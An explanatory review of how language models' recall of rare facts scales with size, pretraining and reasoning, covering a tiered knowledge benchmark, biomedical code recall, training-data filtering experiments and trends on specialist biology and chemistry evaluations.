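Li wanted questions whose answers a model can't work out from other things it knows. GPT-5 wrote 401 of the 1,400 questions, but about 82% of those were easy, even when Li asked for hard ones. He therefore took most of the harder questions from databases. He took 557 from Wikidata, on subjects such as universities, bridges and towns. Another 345 ask for a computer scientist's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with that person's work.

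Six models of increasing capability, from one with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, determine the tiers. Each question belongs to the tier of the weakest model that answers it correctly, and tier 7 contains the questions that none of them can answer. A correct answer earns one mark, naming a scientist's field without supporting detail earns half a mark, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. The overall score is the average of the seven tier scores.

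Li then fitted a line to the scores of 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. With *N* as the number of parameters in billions, it is

score = 24.2 + 15.9 × log<sub>10</sub>*N*.

A typical model with 100 billion parameters scores about 56%, and one with a trillion scores about 72%. Size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores.

| Tier | Sample question | Points gained per tenfold rise in parameters | GPT-4 (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) |
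|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the capital of Norway? | 7.2 | 99 | 100 |
| 2 | Who composed the Enigma Variations? | 14.4 | 99 | 100 |
| 3 | In what year was the Battle of Hastings? | 27.5 | 97 | 99 |
| 4 | When was Lawrence Heritage State Park founded? | 29.7 | 82 | 96 |
| 5 | When was the town of Eliot, Maine, founded? | 22.4 | 67 | 95 |
| 6 | When was the Museu da Misericórdia founded? | 7.7 | 26 | 67 |
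| 7 | Into what water does the river Bolshaya Khopa flow? | 2.2 | 9 | 20 |
| Average | | 15.9 | 68.6 | 82.6 |

The median score on the two easiest tiers was over 98% across the 201 models Li tested, and only very small models did badly on them. Tiers 3 to 5 separate models best. Few open models have learned much of tier 6 or 7, so extra parameters have raised their scores there only a little.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-5.5

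GPT-5.5, released in spring 2026, scored 14 points higher than GPT-4. Since 15.9 points correspond to a tenfold rise in parameters, 14 points correspond to a rise of about 7.6 times (10<sup>14/15.9</sup>). Li calls this a difference in effective capacity, meaning the size of a typical open model with the same score. The score alone doesn't show how much of the difference came from extra parameters rather than better data or longer training.

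The factor of 7.6 is very uncertain. The 90% interval for a single model's size runs from about a third of the estimate to about three times the estimate. If the errors for the two models are independent, the interval for their ratio runs from about 1.5 to 39. Li's fit also has only two reference points above roughly a trillion parameters, so the estimate of 4.7 trillion for GPT-5.5 is an extrapolation. The 14-point difference is much more certain, with a sampling error of about two points either way.

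Tiers 4 to 6 account for about 85% of the improvement, and tiers 1 to 3, the easiest, for only 4%. In tier 6, GPT-5.5 got two and a half times as many marks as GPT-4. On an exam made up only of tiers 1 to 3, knowledge would have looked saturated, with GPT-4 scoring 98.3% and GPT-5.5 99.7%.

Most of the improvement came with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.2 scored 68.0%, slightly less than GPT-4 almost three years earlier, and GPT-5.4 scored 72.3%. OpenAI's pretraining loss followed a similar course, with little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. GPT-4.1 (77.2%) and GPT-5 (75.8%) don't fit this pattern, although GPT-4.1 benefited from guessing. When it didn't know the answer to a hard question, it almost always gave a wrong one instead of declining. Overall, the slowdown in pretraining seems to have delayed the learning of rare facts, at least in OpenAI's main products.

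New training runs did not necessarily add rare facts. Li compared the mistakes that different models made. Two versions of the same model often give the same wrong answer about an obscure subject, while independently trained models almost never do. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer to 56% of the hard questions they both got wrong. Between each release and the next, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the figure was below 10%. OpenAI had apparently retrained or heavily altered the underlying model several times, while its recall of rare facts stayed level or fell. Each comparison covers only 11 to 48 questions, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

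### Reasoning adds little to these scores

Li tested 30 models with and without step-by-step thinking. Thinking raised the score in 18 cases and by 2.3 points on average, about what a 40% increase in parameters would add. The effect was largest in tiers 3 and 4 and disappeared in tier 7. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% either way, so thinking can't explain its lead over GPT-4.

Individual models differed widely from the average. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 17.3 points from thinking, and its tier 6 score rose from 16.5% to 46.4%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 11 points, probably because it declined more questions when it thought before answering.

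This small average gain does not necessarily conflict with Calderon and colleagues' finding that reasoning models can recover around half of the stored facts they fail to recall directly. They used Wikipedia facts, nearly all of which the leading models had stored, and their strict definition of recall left more failures that thinking could correct. If thinking helps mainly with facts that are already stored, its weak effect in Li's hardest tiers suggests that most models had never learned the facts in those tiers. Thinking raised GPT-5's tier 6 score only from 44% to 46%, so GPT-5.5's 67% probably reflects facts that GPT-5 had not stored.

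### Newer models of the same size

Developers have become much better at training small models, so a new model might know more than an old one of the same size. According to the "densing law", the number of parameters needed for a given level of capability halves every three and a half months. If that applied to rare facts, scores on Li's test would rise by about 1.29 points a month for models of a fixed size.

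Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found that scores rose by 0.13 percentage points a month. This trend is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.19). If there were no real trend, one at least this strong would still appear by chance about 19% of the time. For example, Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, scored 46.5%, and the newer Gemma 4, with 31 billion, scored 47.0%.

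Some progress is still possible, since the 95% confidence interval extends to 0.33 points a month, or about four points a year. That would equal the gain from nearly doubling a model's size each year. Some families did improve. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, with nine billion parameters, scored 44.1% with thinking, almost ten points more than the slightly smaller Qwen 2.5 7B scored without it. DeepSeek V4 Flash, with only 284 billion parameters, scored 74.8%, about what Li's line predicts for a model five times as large. Still, the data clearly rule out anything close to the densing law for rare facts.

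Results on other tests were very different. At a fixed model size, scores rose by about two points a month on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, by 0.58 on MMLU, and by only 0.03 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The scores come from the models' developers, and Li had SimpleQA results for only ten models, but the difference is large. A newer small model can be much better at answering science questions than an older one of the same size while storing hardly any more rare facts.

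### Why a well-known subject isn't enough

A larger training run won't necessarily teach a model every fact about a well-known subject. Li compared questions whose answer is a name with questions whose answer is a year. For obscure subjects, models got about 30% of the names and 26% of the years. For the most prominent subjects, they got 73% of the names but only 47% of the years. A famous bridge's name may appear in thousands of documents, but few of them include the year it opened.

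The same effect appears in other kinds of facts. Given how prominent the subjects were, models were more accurate than expected on the founding years of journals and less accurate than expected on those of towns. Citations mention journals constantly and often include dates, whereas a town's founding date may appear only in the history section of its Wikipedia page.

For computer scientists, citation counts and a related measure explained only about 35% of the variation in how often models recognised someone. At least 86% of models recognised people who were connected with widely used software or had their own Wikipedia page. Tutorials and documentation probably contribute, because they repeat a person's name far more often than academic papers do. Li concludes that a model's recall of a fact depends on how many documents state it alongside the right name. He didn't observe those counts directly,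 and the audit behind his explanation covered only 20 researchers.

### How far to trust the scores

For models that avoid guessing, scores on this test are lower limits on what they know. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, but its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. In tier 5, the newer model declined to answer 85% of the questions, compared with 15% for the older one. It probably hadn't lost that much knowledge. The questions are harmless, so it likely declined because Anthropic had trained it to avoid guessing.

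Deducting marks for wrong answers has the opposite effect. When Li deducted a full mark for each one, the estimated size of Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 0.5 to 1.2 trillion parameters, while that of GPT-4.1 fell from 2.2 to 1.2 trillion.

The original version of the study had more serious faults. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, flagged about 9% of the questions as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of those about computer scientists, often because several researchers had the same name. They also found that Li's code raised negative tier scores to zero, although he wrote that it didn't. Small models guess wildly on hard questions, so this raised their scores the most, which flattened the fitted line and inflated the estimates for large models.

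Correcting both problems cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion, only 1.1 times the corrected figure for GPT-5. Li replied that his AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. His revised version removes 89 questions and no longer deducts marks for wrong answers. Its estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion, more than twice its estimate for GPT-5. The estimated increase from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 depends so heavily on the scoring that the share of questions answered correctly is better evidence than any estimate of parameters. In every check that Sturb and LawrenceC tried, models of a fixed size still showed no improvement.

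Gemini 3 Flash graded all the answers. Li's manual check found errors in only 0.1% to 0.2% of its judgments. But Sturb and LawrenceC found that Gemini gave Anthropic's models full marks on the computer scientist questions unusually often, by about 16 percentage points, perhaps because Claude tends to cite more evidence.

Tier 6 contains only questions that another Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered correctly. This inflates that model's score on the tier, so Li leaves the Gemini 3 family out of his ranking. Selecting questions this way may also favour recent models over GPT-4, because models trained on similar text are likely to know similar facts.

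In the three hardest tiers, 43% of the questions are about computer scientists, and most of the others concern institutions, places and creative works. They don't test findings in biology or chemistry. The results show that larger models have learned more rare facts of certain kinds, but other evidence is needed to establish whether the same is true of scientific facts.

### GPT-4.5 as a natural experiment

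Li's results don't include GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but OpenAI's own tests show what a larger pretraining run added. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the model's broader knowledge to more compute and data and to better architecture and optimisation. Because GPT-4.5 doesn't reason before answering, comparing it with GPT-4o and the reasoning models of the time helps separate the effects of pretraining from those of reasoning.

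GPT-4.5 doesn't isolate the effect of more pretraining, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including its post-training methods. OpenAI also hasn't published the amount of extra pretraining. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) calls the model OpenAI's largest and says that it improves on GPT-4's computational efficiency by more than ten times. This doesn't mean that the model was ten times as large or used ten times as much compute. The estimate of roughly ten times the training compute came from Interconnects.

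| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, correct | 28% | 78% | 55% | not given |
| PersonQA, hallucinated | 52% | 19% | 20% | not given |
| SimpleQA, correct | 38.2% | 62.5% | 47% | 15% |
| SimpleQA, hallucinated | 61.8% | 37.1% | 44% | 80.3% |
| GPQA science questions, correct | 53.6% | 71.4% | not given | 79.7% |

PersonQA tests models on publicly available facts about people. Accuracy rose from 28% for GPT-4o to 78% for GPT-4.5, and the rate of invented answers fell by more than half. Some of the rise could come from GPT-4.5 answering more often. If both rates are shares of all the questions, GPT-4o gave neither a correct nor an invented answer about 20% of the time, compared with 3% for GPT-4.5. But even if GPT-4o had answered all of those questions correctly, it would have scored only 48%.

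SimpleQA avoids this problem because both models attempted nearly every question. GPT-4.5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4o, and Data Phoenix's *OpenAI releases the long-awaited GPT-4.5 Orion* noted that it also outscored the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini. But it was wrong more than a third of the time, which Futurism's *OpenAI admits GPT-4.5 hallucinates* treated as the more important result. GPT-4.5 still had many ordinary facts left to learn after OpenAI's largest pretraining run.

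These comparisons probably overstate the progress since 2023 because their baseline is GPT-4o, which scored 65.4% on Li's test, three points below GPT-4. Some of GPT-4.5's advantage over GPT-4o may be knowledge that GPT-4 already had.

The results for o3-mini show that a model can be good at solving scientific problems even if its recall is poor. It got only 15% of SimpleQA right, less than a quarter of GPT-4.5's score, but beat GPT-4.5 by eight points on graduate-level science. Pretraining helped on the science test too, since GPT-4.5 scored almost 18 points higher than GPT-4o, but it wasn't the only way to get a high score, or the most effective.

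### GPT-4.5 on biology and chemistry

OpenAI also tested GPT-4.5 for dangerous capabilities. On most of these tests, it scored below o1, o3-mini and deep research, an OpenAI system that can search the web. The table gives the chemical and biological results. Unless marked otherwise, the GPT-4.5 scores are for the released model, after safety training.

| Test | GPT-4.5 | Other models | Human specialists or average |
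|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on biological risk, five groups of questions, before safety training | 25%, 28%, 59%, 0%, 19% | not given | not given |
| Virology troubleshooting with images, multiple choice | 56% | GPT-4o about 41%; models since o1 similar to GPT-4.5 | 40% |
| BioLP-Bench, short answers about laboratory protocols | 29% | o1, o3-mini and deep research all higher | 38.4% |
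| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 18% | o1 24%; deep research 28% | median 42%; consensus 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, multiple choice | 72% | deep research 72% | 80th percentile 63%; consensus 80% |
| WMDP biology | 83% before safety training, 85% after | o1 and o3-mini 86%; deep research with browsing 90% | not given |

GPT-4 scored 81.6% on WMDP biology, and GPT-4.5 scored only about one to three points higher. Corrected for guessing, GPT-4's score is about 75% and GPT-4.5's is between 77% and 80%. Both models' scores appear to come from the early set of 1,520 questions. GPT-4.5's pretraining run greatly improved recall of facts about people but added little to this score, either because there was little left to learn or because the test was no longer sensitive enough to measure the improvement.

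On the virology test, however, GPT-4.5 outscored GPT-4o by about 15 points and matched reasoning models, which suggests that pretraining can still help with specialist multiple-choice questions. It also scored nine points higher than GPT-4o on a separate test of expert radiological and nuclear knowledge. But on the two protocol tests where models had to write their own answers, GPT-4.5 scored below both reasoning models and human experts.

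OpenAI rated the model's chemical and biological risk as medium because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. The tests still provide little evidence about chemistry. All the benchmarks named in the table concern biology, and OpenAI ran the WMDP chemistry questions but did not report the score in the system card. OpenAI also cautions in the card that its work on hallucinations doesn't cover fields such as chemistry.

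Safety measures also make the results harder to interpret. The released version of GPT-4.5 scored 0% on all five groups of long written questions because it refused to answer them. Before training, OpenAI had filtered out a narrow set of weapons-related data with little or no legitimate use. This might have lowered the scores on the most sensitive questions, but it can't have removed most of the proxy biology, given the model's WMDP score. The system card doesn't compare GPT-4.5 with an unfiltered version, so the filter's effect is unknown.

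### Recall tests after GPT-4.5

By mid-2026, the best models were approaching the maximum score on SimpleQA, according to Li. They still scored well below the maximum on the hardest tiers of his own test, where Claude Fable 5 got 60% in tier 6 and 20% in tier 7, and GPT-5.5 had similar scores. AIMS's *IKP*, the test's entry in a Stanford catalogue, also lists it as unsaturated.

How much models appear to have left to learn depends on where the facts come from. Larger pretraining runs can add very little to the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested. But GPT-5 scored only 44% on Li's tier 6, where many questions concern people and places that few documents describe. Part of this contrast may arise because a model can store a fact without being able to recall it unaided. Calderon and colleagues concluded that larger models store more facts but don't necessarily recall them more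 easily.

*SimpleQA Verified* (2025) removes faulty questions from SimpleQA, a test of recall, leaving 1,000. Average scores barely changed, which suggests that errors in the original had not seriously distorted its results. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led on both versions and also scored higher on Li's test than the OpenAI models released before GPT-5.5.

The test's scoring reduces the problem of caution. According to *Thomson* (2026), which includes the test in its own evaluation, the main score, F1, balances attempting every question against answering only when confident. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. If one model attempts all 100 questions and gets 60 right, its F1 is 60%. If another attempts 70 and gets 55 right, its shares are 55% and 78.6%, and its F1 is about 65%. Li's scoring would rank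 the first model higher.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes another test without tools, with 2,104 questions based on what users want to know. It keeps half of them private and selects questions that were difficult for a group of open models. All the answers are in Wikipedia, so the test measures whether models can recall difficult facts from a source they have very likely seen, but it can't measure what they know beyond that source.

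Search nearly eliminates the differences that these tests measure. When models could use tools, they got almost every question in SimpleQA Verified right.

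## Do biological and chemical facts follow the same rule?

Most of the evidence that models recall a fact better when it appears more often in their training text comes from questions about people, places and creative works. In biology, the same pattern is clear for arbitrary facts, such as the code that a database assigns to a symptom. Models recall many of the common codes but almost none of the rare ones. Exposure matters less when a model can work out a fact from a name. Experiments that removed biology documents from the training text confirm that the tested knowledge comes from those documents, but they don't show how often a fact has to appear for a model to learn it. There is much less evidence for chemistry.

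### Codes for symptoms, genes and proteins

Biologists use standard codes to identify the things they study unambiguously in databases. In the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what gene products do and where in the cell they do it, the nucleus has the code GO:0005634. Nobody could deduce that number, so a model that supplies it has almost certainly learned it.

In *Mapping Biomedical Ontology Terms to IDs*, Do, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2024) asked GPT-4 for the codes that match thousands of biomedical terms. OpenAI keeps GPT-4's training text secret, so they estimated the model's exposure to each term and code by counting how often it appeared in PubMed Central, a free archive of full-text biomedical papers.

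| GPT-4 had to supply | Names tested | Average count of the name | Average count of the code | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom code | 18,800 | 22,255 | 1 | 8% |
| Gene Ontology code | 1,839 | 72,887 | 17 | 33% |
| Protein database number | 3,979 | 19,016 | 29 | 46% |
| Gene symbol | 3,974 | 19,026 | 11,366 | 95% |

The names are common in every row, and accuracy rises with how often the code appears. For the first three kinds of code, the correlation with whether GPT-4 got the code right was just over 0.3 for the code's count and between 0.03 and 0.14 for the name's count. A model can therefore be trained on thousands of papers that mention a symptom without learning its code.

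If you picked one Gene Ontology code that GPT-4 got right and one that it got wrong, the one it got right would have the higher count in the archive about 90% of the time. The count that best separated right answers from wrong ones was only four. But codes also appear in databases and on web pages outside the archive, so a code with a count of four may have appeared many more times in the training data.

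*Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025) compared nine possible predictors of whether GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1 model would match a term to its code. How much people had used a code was the best predictor, while the length of the term and its place in the catalogue's hierarchy mattered little. Symptom codes that began with three zeros were also easier, perhaps because of how models split numbers into tokens. Database curators had never used 40% of the symptom terms to describe a disease, or 54% of the cell-component terms to describe a protein. The models got only 0.3% of the unused symptom terms and 0.4% of the unused cell-component terms right. Excluding unused terms would raise GPT-4o's score from 9% to about 15% on symptoms, and from 18% to about 39% on cell components.

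Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?*, tested GPT-4 on the whole Gene Ontology, and it got 13% of the almost 43,000 codes right. It got 37% right in ICD-10, the international classification of diseases, but only about 1% in a less widely used catalogue of anatomy. The researchers then sorted the codes into 50 groups by the number of web pages that contained both the code and its name. GPT-4 tended to be more accurate on groups that appeared on more pages, with a rank correlation of 0.98 for the Gene Ontology and 0.92 for ICD-10.

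These correlations are much higher than Do and colleagues' 0.3, partly because averaging over a group evens out chance variation among individual codes. Frequency predicts very well what share of a group of facts a model knows, but much less well whether it knows any particular one.

Anyone can download the complete Gene Ontology, so GPT-4's training text may well have included it. If so, one complete list was not enough to teach the model most of the codes. More than 90% of its wrong answers were real codes for other terms, often ones with similar names. This resembles the interference between similar facts that researchers have found with artificial statements.

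Bombieri and colleagues also tested Pythia, an open model whose developers disclosed that its training text included PubMed. Of the 15,543 anatomy codes, 15,494 do not appear in PubMed, and Pythia got none of the 15,543 right. It was more accurate on Gene Ontology codes that appear more often in PubMed, but it got less than 1% of the Gene Ontology codes right overall.

### When the name gives the answer away

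Gene symbols look like an exception to the rule. GPT-4 supplied 95% of them, and Do and colleagues found no relationship between a symbol's frequency and the model's accuracy. One reason is that symbols usually abbreviate names, as TP53 does for tumor protein p53. Another is that even the rarest symbols tested had counts above 100, so all of them may have been common enough for GPT-4 to learn. The test covered only the 4,000 or so most heavily annotated human proteins and left out about 16,000 others.

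Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *From Memorization to Generalization*, gave similar tasks to models of different sizes.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom to code | 0.4% | 4.7% | 8.8% |
| Cell component to Gene Ontology code | 2.4% | 17.5% | 35.6% |
| Protein to gene symbol | 73.7% | 88.9% | 95.3% |
| Gene symbol to protein | 22.8% | 51.6% | 59.7% |

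As with trivia, the stronger models gained most on facts of medium difficulty, and reversing a question made it harder. GPT-4o was far more reliable at giving a protein's symbol than at identifying the protein from its symbol.

Pericharla and colleagues then trained the smallest model on 200 pairs of each kind, using five wordings of every question. It learned many of the Gene Ontology codes but very few of the symptom codes, even though both appeared equally often in this training. They attribute the difference to pretraining, when the model had probably encountered the Gene Ontology codes more often and partly learned them. Gene symbols were the only kind for which training also improved its answers about pairs it hadn't been trained on, because a model that learns how symbols abbreviate names can guess new ones.

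Much of biology is more like gene symbols than database codes, because names describe functions and related organisms share features. A model can therefore infer some facts it has rarely read. Tests that use arbitrary codes probably make exposure look more important than it is for biology as a whole.

### Hospital shorthand and rare diseases

Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, came closer to measuring exposure directly by counting abbreviations in open collections of training text. They took 100 abbreviations from hospital discharge notes and estimated how many documents used each in its medical sense. Because an abbreviation can have several meanings (CA may be cancer or California), they had GPT-4o check samples of up to 500 documents. Models did better on the more frequent abbreviations.

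Some shorthand that doctors use every day hardly appears in these collections. "AVSS", for "afebrile, vital signs stable", occurred 10,766 times in the hospital notes but in only about 12 documents in Dolma, a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens. "GBM", for the brain tumour glioblastoma, occurred 1,824 times in the notes and in about 204,000 Dolma documents. Knowledge that is routine in a profession can therefore be rare in a model's training data if people in that profession record it mainly in private documents.

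Yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 96% of the abbreviations right, while a small model trained on Dolma got 54%. Anthropic may have trained Claude on more medical text, or Claude may have worked out some meanings from context. Either way, a leading model may know a fact that is rare in one public collection.

In *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases*, Groza, Marcello and colleagues (2025) asked six models for the genes and main symptoms associated with 10,892 rare diseases. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet named over 60% of the known genes, but their lists of symptoms had little in common with those in expert databases. The median overlap was below 0.10 for every model, measured as the number of symptoms on both lists divided by the number on either.

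The scoring exaggerates this weakness. If a database lists 15 symptoms and a model names five of them without a mistake, the model scores 0.33. When the researchers gave credit for closely related symptoms, the commercial models scored about 0.55. A diagnostic program also ranked diseases nearly as well with the models' lists as with the experts' lists, so knowledge that doesn't match the reference can still be useful.

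The models' scores barely rose when Groza and colleagues limited the comparison to symptoms that most patients have. Their results neither confirm nor refute the frequency rule, because they compared the models with databases, not with publication counts. A symptom that most patients have can still appear in few documents if the disease is rare.

### Chemistry

Chemical names offer a similar test, because databases and drawing software can supply the answers almost perfectly. In *ChemInsight*, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the common names of compounds and asked for other ways of writing them. The models got 45% to 79% of the systematic names right, but only 29% to 57% of the structures in SMILES, which represents a molecule as a string of characters. They did much better on questions about the properties of compounds, where reasoning models scored about 90%.

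Rarity may explain some of the mistakes, but Hu and colleagues did not measure how often each compound appears in text. Systematic names and SMILES strings also follow rules, so a model can know a molecule's structure and still write it down incorrectly. There were only 50 of these simple questions, and a single wrong character could make an answer wrong.

Results on ChemBench, a larger benchmark with 2,634 questions, are also ambiguous. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 61% on it and the reasoning model o1 scored 64%. The small gain could mean that the models lacked facts, which reasoning can't supply. But according to the same paper, models can often answer ChemBench questions by eliminating options, which may also narrow the gap. GPT-4's low score on the chemistry part of WMDP could therefore reflect rarer facts, difficult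 notation or both.

### Taking the documents away

Most of these results are correlations. The most direct evidence of cause in biology comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who trained models with and without documents about the topics in WMDP. Kandpal and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which they deleted documents relevant to trivia questions.

The researchers began with 15,231 research papers on the proxy topics and used a language model to extract technical terms that rarely appear in general text, ending with a list of 6,178. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms. It removed 8.42% of the documents (about 35 million) in the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final phase with more scientific text. A less strict version used a second program to review the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. All the models trained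 on the same number of tokens.

The table gives scores on the harder-to-guess WMDP questions, on questions without answer options, and on all of MMLU. Chance is 25% on all three.

| Filter | Harder-to-guess questions | No options shown | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 36% | 45% |
| Strict in both phases | 35% | 24% | 43% |
| Strict, then gentle in the final phase | 34% | 27% | 45% |
| Gentle in both phases | 35% | 26% | 44% |

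Filtering removed about two fifths of the model's above-chance accuracy on the harder-to-guess questions, and nearly all of it when no answer options were shown. It had little effect on the model's scores in high-school and college biology.

Exam skill alone doesn't explain the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models. O'Brien and colleagues gave the unfiltered model and a filtered one almost 99,000 practice documents with multiple-choice questions, after removing any with too many listed terms. Both scores rose by about two points, so the gap remained. The filtered models also did well on a separate test when they could read a passage containing the answer, which suggests that they lacked the facts rather than the ability to understand them.

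The tested knowledge therefore came mainly from a minority of documents on specialist subjects, and the models couldn't reconstruct it from general biology. That minority is probably well below 8% of all documents, because the list of terms also matched many harmless ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge in general comes from a small subset of training documents.

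However, the filter was unusually well matched to the test, because its terms came from papers in a collection that includes papers the WMDP questions were based on. A filter for another subject might miss more if no such collection were available.

The experiment also can't show whether the facts were common or rare in the training data, because the filter removed whole topics regardless of how often each fact appeared. To find out how many exposures a model needs to learn each fact, researchers would have to remove different shares of the relevant documents and train a model on each version.

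Anthropic ran a similar experiment that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing harmful text reduced a model's lead over chance on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% and left its useful abilities intact. On a four-choice test, where chance is 25%, a model that had scored 55% would then score 45%. The remaining lead could come from documents the filter missed, from harmless text that contains the same facts, or from clues in the questions.

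### How scientists publish what they find

The scientific literature repeats some facts far more than others, even when they come from the same paper. Suppose a beekeeping study finds that a certain syrup helps colonies survive the winter. If two hundred later papers, ten reviews and a textbook repeat the finding, it has 212 exposures including the original. The exact sugar concentration appears only in the methods section of the first paper, because later researchers write that they "followed the earlier method" and cite it. Counting documents about the syrup would give 212 for both facts, even though the concentration has only one exposure.

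Reviews and textbooks also restate findings in new words, which helps models use them. But a measurement in a table may never appear in a sentence. The gap can be very large, as it is between symptom names and their codes.

Paywalls probably widen the gap. Pythia's training text contained about 90 gigabytes of full papers from PubMed Central and 19 gigabytes of PubMed abstracts. If a collection includes only the abstract of a paywalled paper, a model can learn the paper's main finding but not its detailed method. However, commercial developers may have access to more full papers, and authors often post free copies elsewhere.

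Details aren't always rare, though. If hundreds of laboratories use the same technique and describe it in full, its standard temperatures and quantities may appear more often than most research findings. Details can also appear in documents about other topics. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and found that models can learn effectively from short passages within documents. Counting documents by topic would miss such passages.

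### Are weapons-relevant facts common or rare?

Much of this knowledge is probably common. Doctors, public health agencies and industry study many of the same organisms and chemicals for legitimate purposes, and their findings pass into reviews and textbooks. Zephyr-7B did about as well on the WMDP questions that experts had withheld as on the public ones, so sensitive facts aren't necessarily obscure. Small models also have most of the proxy biology knowledge that GPT-4 had. They learn rare facts poorly, so much of that knowledge must be fairly well documented.

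The argument that these facts are rare depends on procedural details. Carrying out a scientific procedure takes more than general principles, and some of the necessary details may appear in a single methods section or in no public document. Badhe and colleagues include procedures and tacit know-how among the kinds of specialist knowledge that are sparsely documented. Governments and researchers can also leave the most sensitive results unpublished. The specialists who tested GPT-4 found that its multi-step answers were especially likely to be vague or wrong. One would expect this if the model knew the principles but not the details, although weak reasoning could have the same effect.

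Both arguments are probably right about different parts of the subject, since principles are mostly common and particulars are more often rare. If so, an average score can be misleading. Suppose a harmless laboratory task depends on 20 facts, 19 of them in every textbook and one in a single paper. A model that knows only the 19 would score 95% on a test of all 20 but couldn't recall everything the task requires.

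Nobody has published evidence that would settle whether biological and chemical facts follow the same rule. Researchers would need a list of the relevant facts, a count of how often each one appears in a model's training text, and the results of testing the model on them. Publishing such a list would be dangerous. Proxy questions are an imperfect substitute because they need clear answers that other experts can check, so their writers may favour better-documented facts.

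Stella Biderman, who worked on the filtering experiment with O'Brien, told Fortune for *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that companies are also "incredibly secretive" about their training text. OpenAI has disclosed that it filtered hazardous biosecurity material from the training text of its open-weights model, so counts from public collections could overstate what such a model was trained on. Even exact counts would mainly predict what share of the facts a model has learned, and finding out whether it has learned a particular dangerous detail would still require prompting it.

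## Did specialist biology and chemistry scores keep rising, and why?

Scores on specialist biology tests rose a great deal after 2023, which is the strongest evidence against the view that models had already learned nearly everything relevant. On one set of difficult biology questions, the best models went from below the expert baseline in 2023 to 60% above it by late 2025. The cause is less clear. Models may have stored more facts or become better at reasoning with the facts they had, and testers may have improved their elicitation, meaning the prompts, settings and tools that bring out what a model can do. Comparisons between models with the same or similar pretraining suggest that extra thinking explains much of the improvement on the hardest tests.

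### Overtaking people with PhDs

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading models since November 2023. In May 2024, it published results for five unnamed models already in public use. The models answered more than 600 unpublished questions in their own words. The basic biology questions covered material common in textbooks, while the advanced biology and chemistry questions required knowledge from particular papers or laboratory experience. Human experts answered the same kinds of questions, with web search and up to an hour for each one.

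Basic biology was the easiest subject for the models, but most of them did about as well as the experts on the advanced questions, so models of that generation already had a good deal of specialist knowledge. The comparison with experts is rough because only three people answered the advanced chemistry questions and 11 shared the advanced biology ones.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers a longer period. It uses two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, with expert baselines of 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. AISI reports the models' biology scores relative to the experts' as −0.4 in 2022 and +0.6 in 2025. These must be proportions of the baseline, because 40 percentage points below 38% would be negative. The best models' scores therefore rose from about 23% to about 61%. They first passed the expert baseline at the beginning of 2024.

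The best models of 2023 got no more than about 38% of these biology questions right, and their successors got more than 1.5 times as many right. At least 15 of the 38 points gained since 2022 came before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Reasoning training can't explain that part of the rise, so better pretraining probably contributed to it.

Chemistry lagged behind biology, although AISI said in late 2025 that it was quickly catching up. Some of the lag may be due to the chemistry experts' higher baseline score. A model that scored 61% on both sets would be 60% above the biology experts but only 27% above the chemistry experts.

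Models' practical skills improved later than their knowledge. In mid-2024, a model first beat the experts at working out why an experiment had failed, and in mid-2025 a model first did so from photographs. By late 2025, the best models scored a little over 80% on written troubleshooting questions, compared with 44% for the experts.

### Two harder tests

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 troubleshooting questions, some with images, and excludes overtly hazardous material. For each question, a model must select all the true statements in a list and none of the false ones. Tests in this format list four to ten statements per question, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026).

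World Class Biology, also from SecureBio, has 96 advanced biology questions that only a handful of specialists in the world could answer. Models write their own answers, and a marking scheme lists what each answer must and must not include. The test isn't public, according to *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), so models are unlikely to have learned the answers from a leaked copy.

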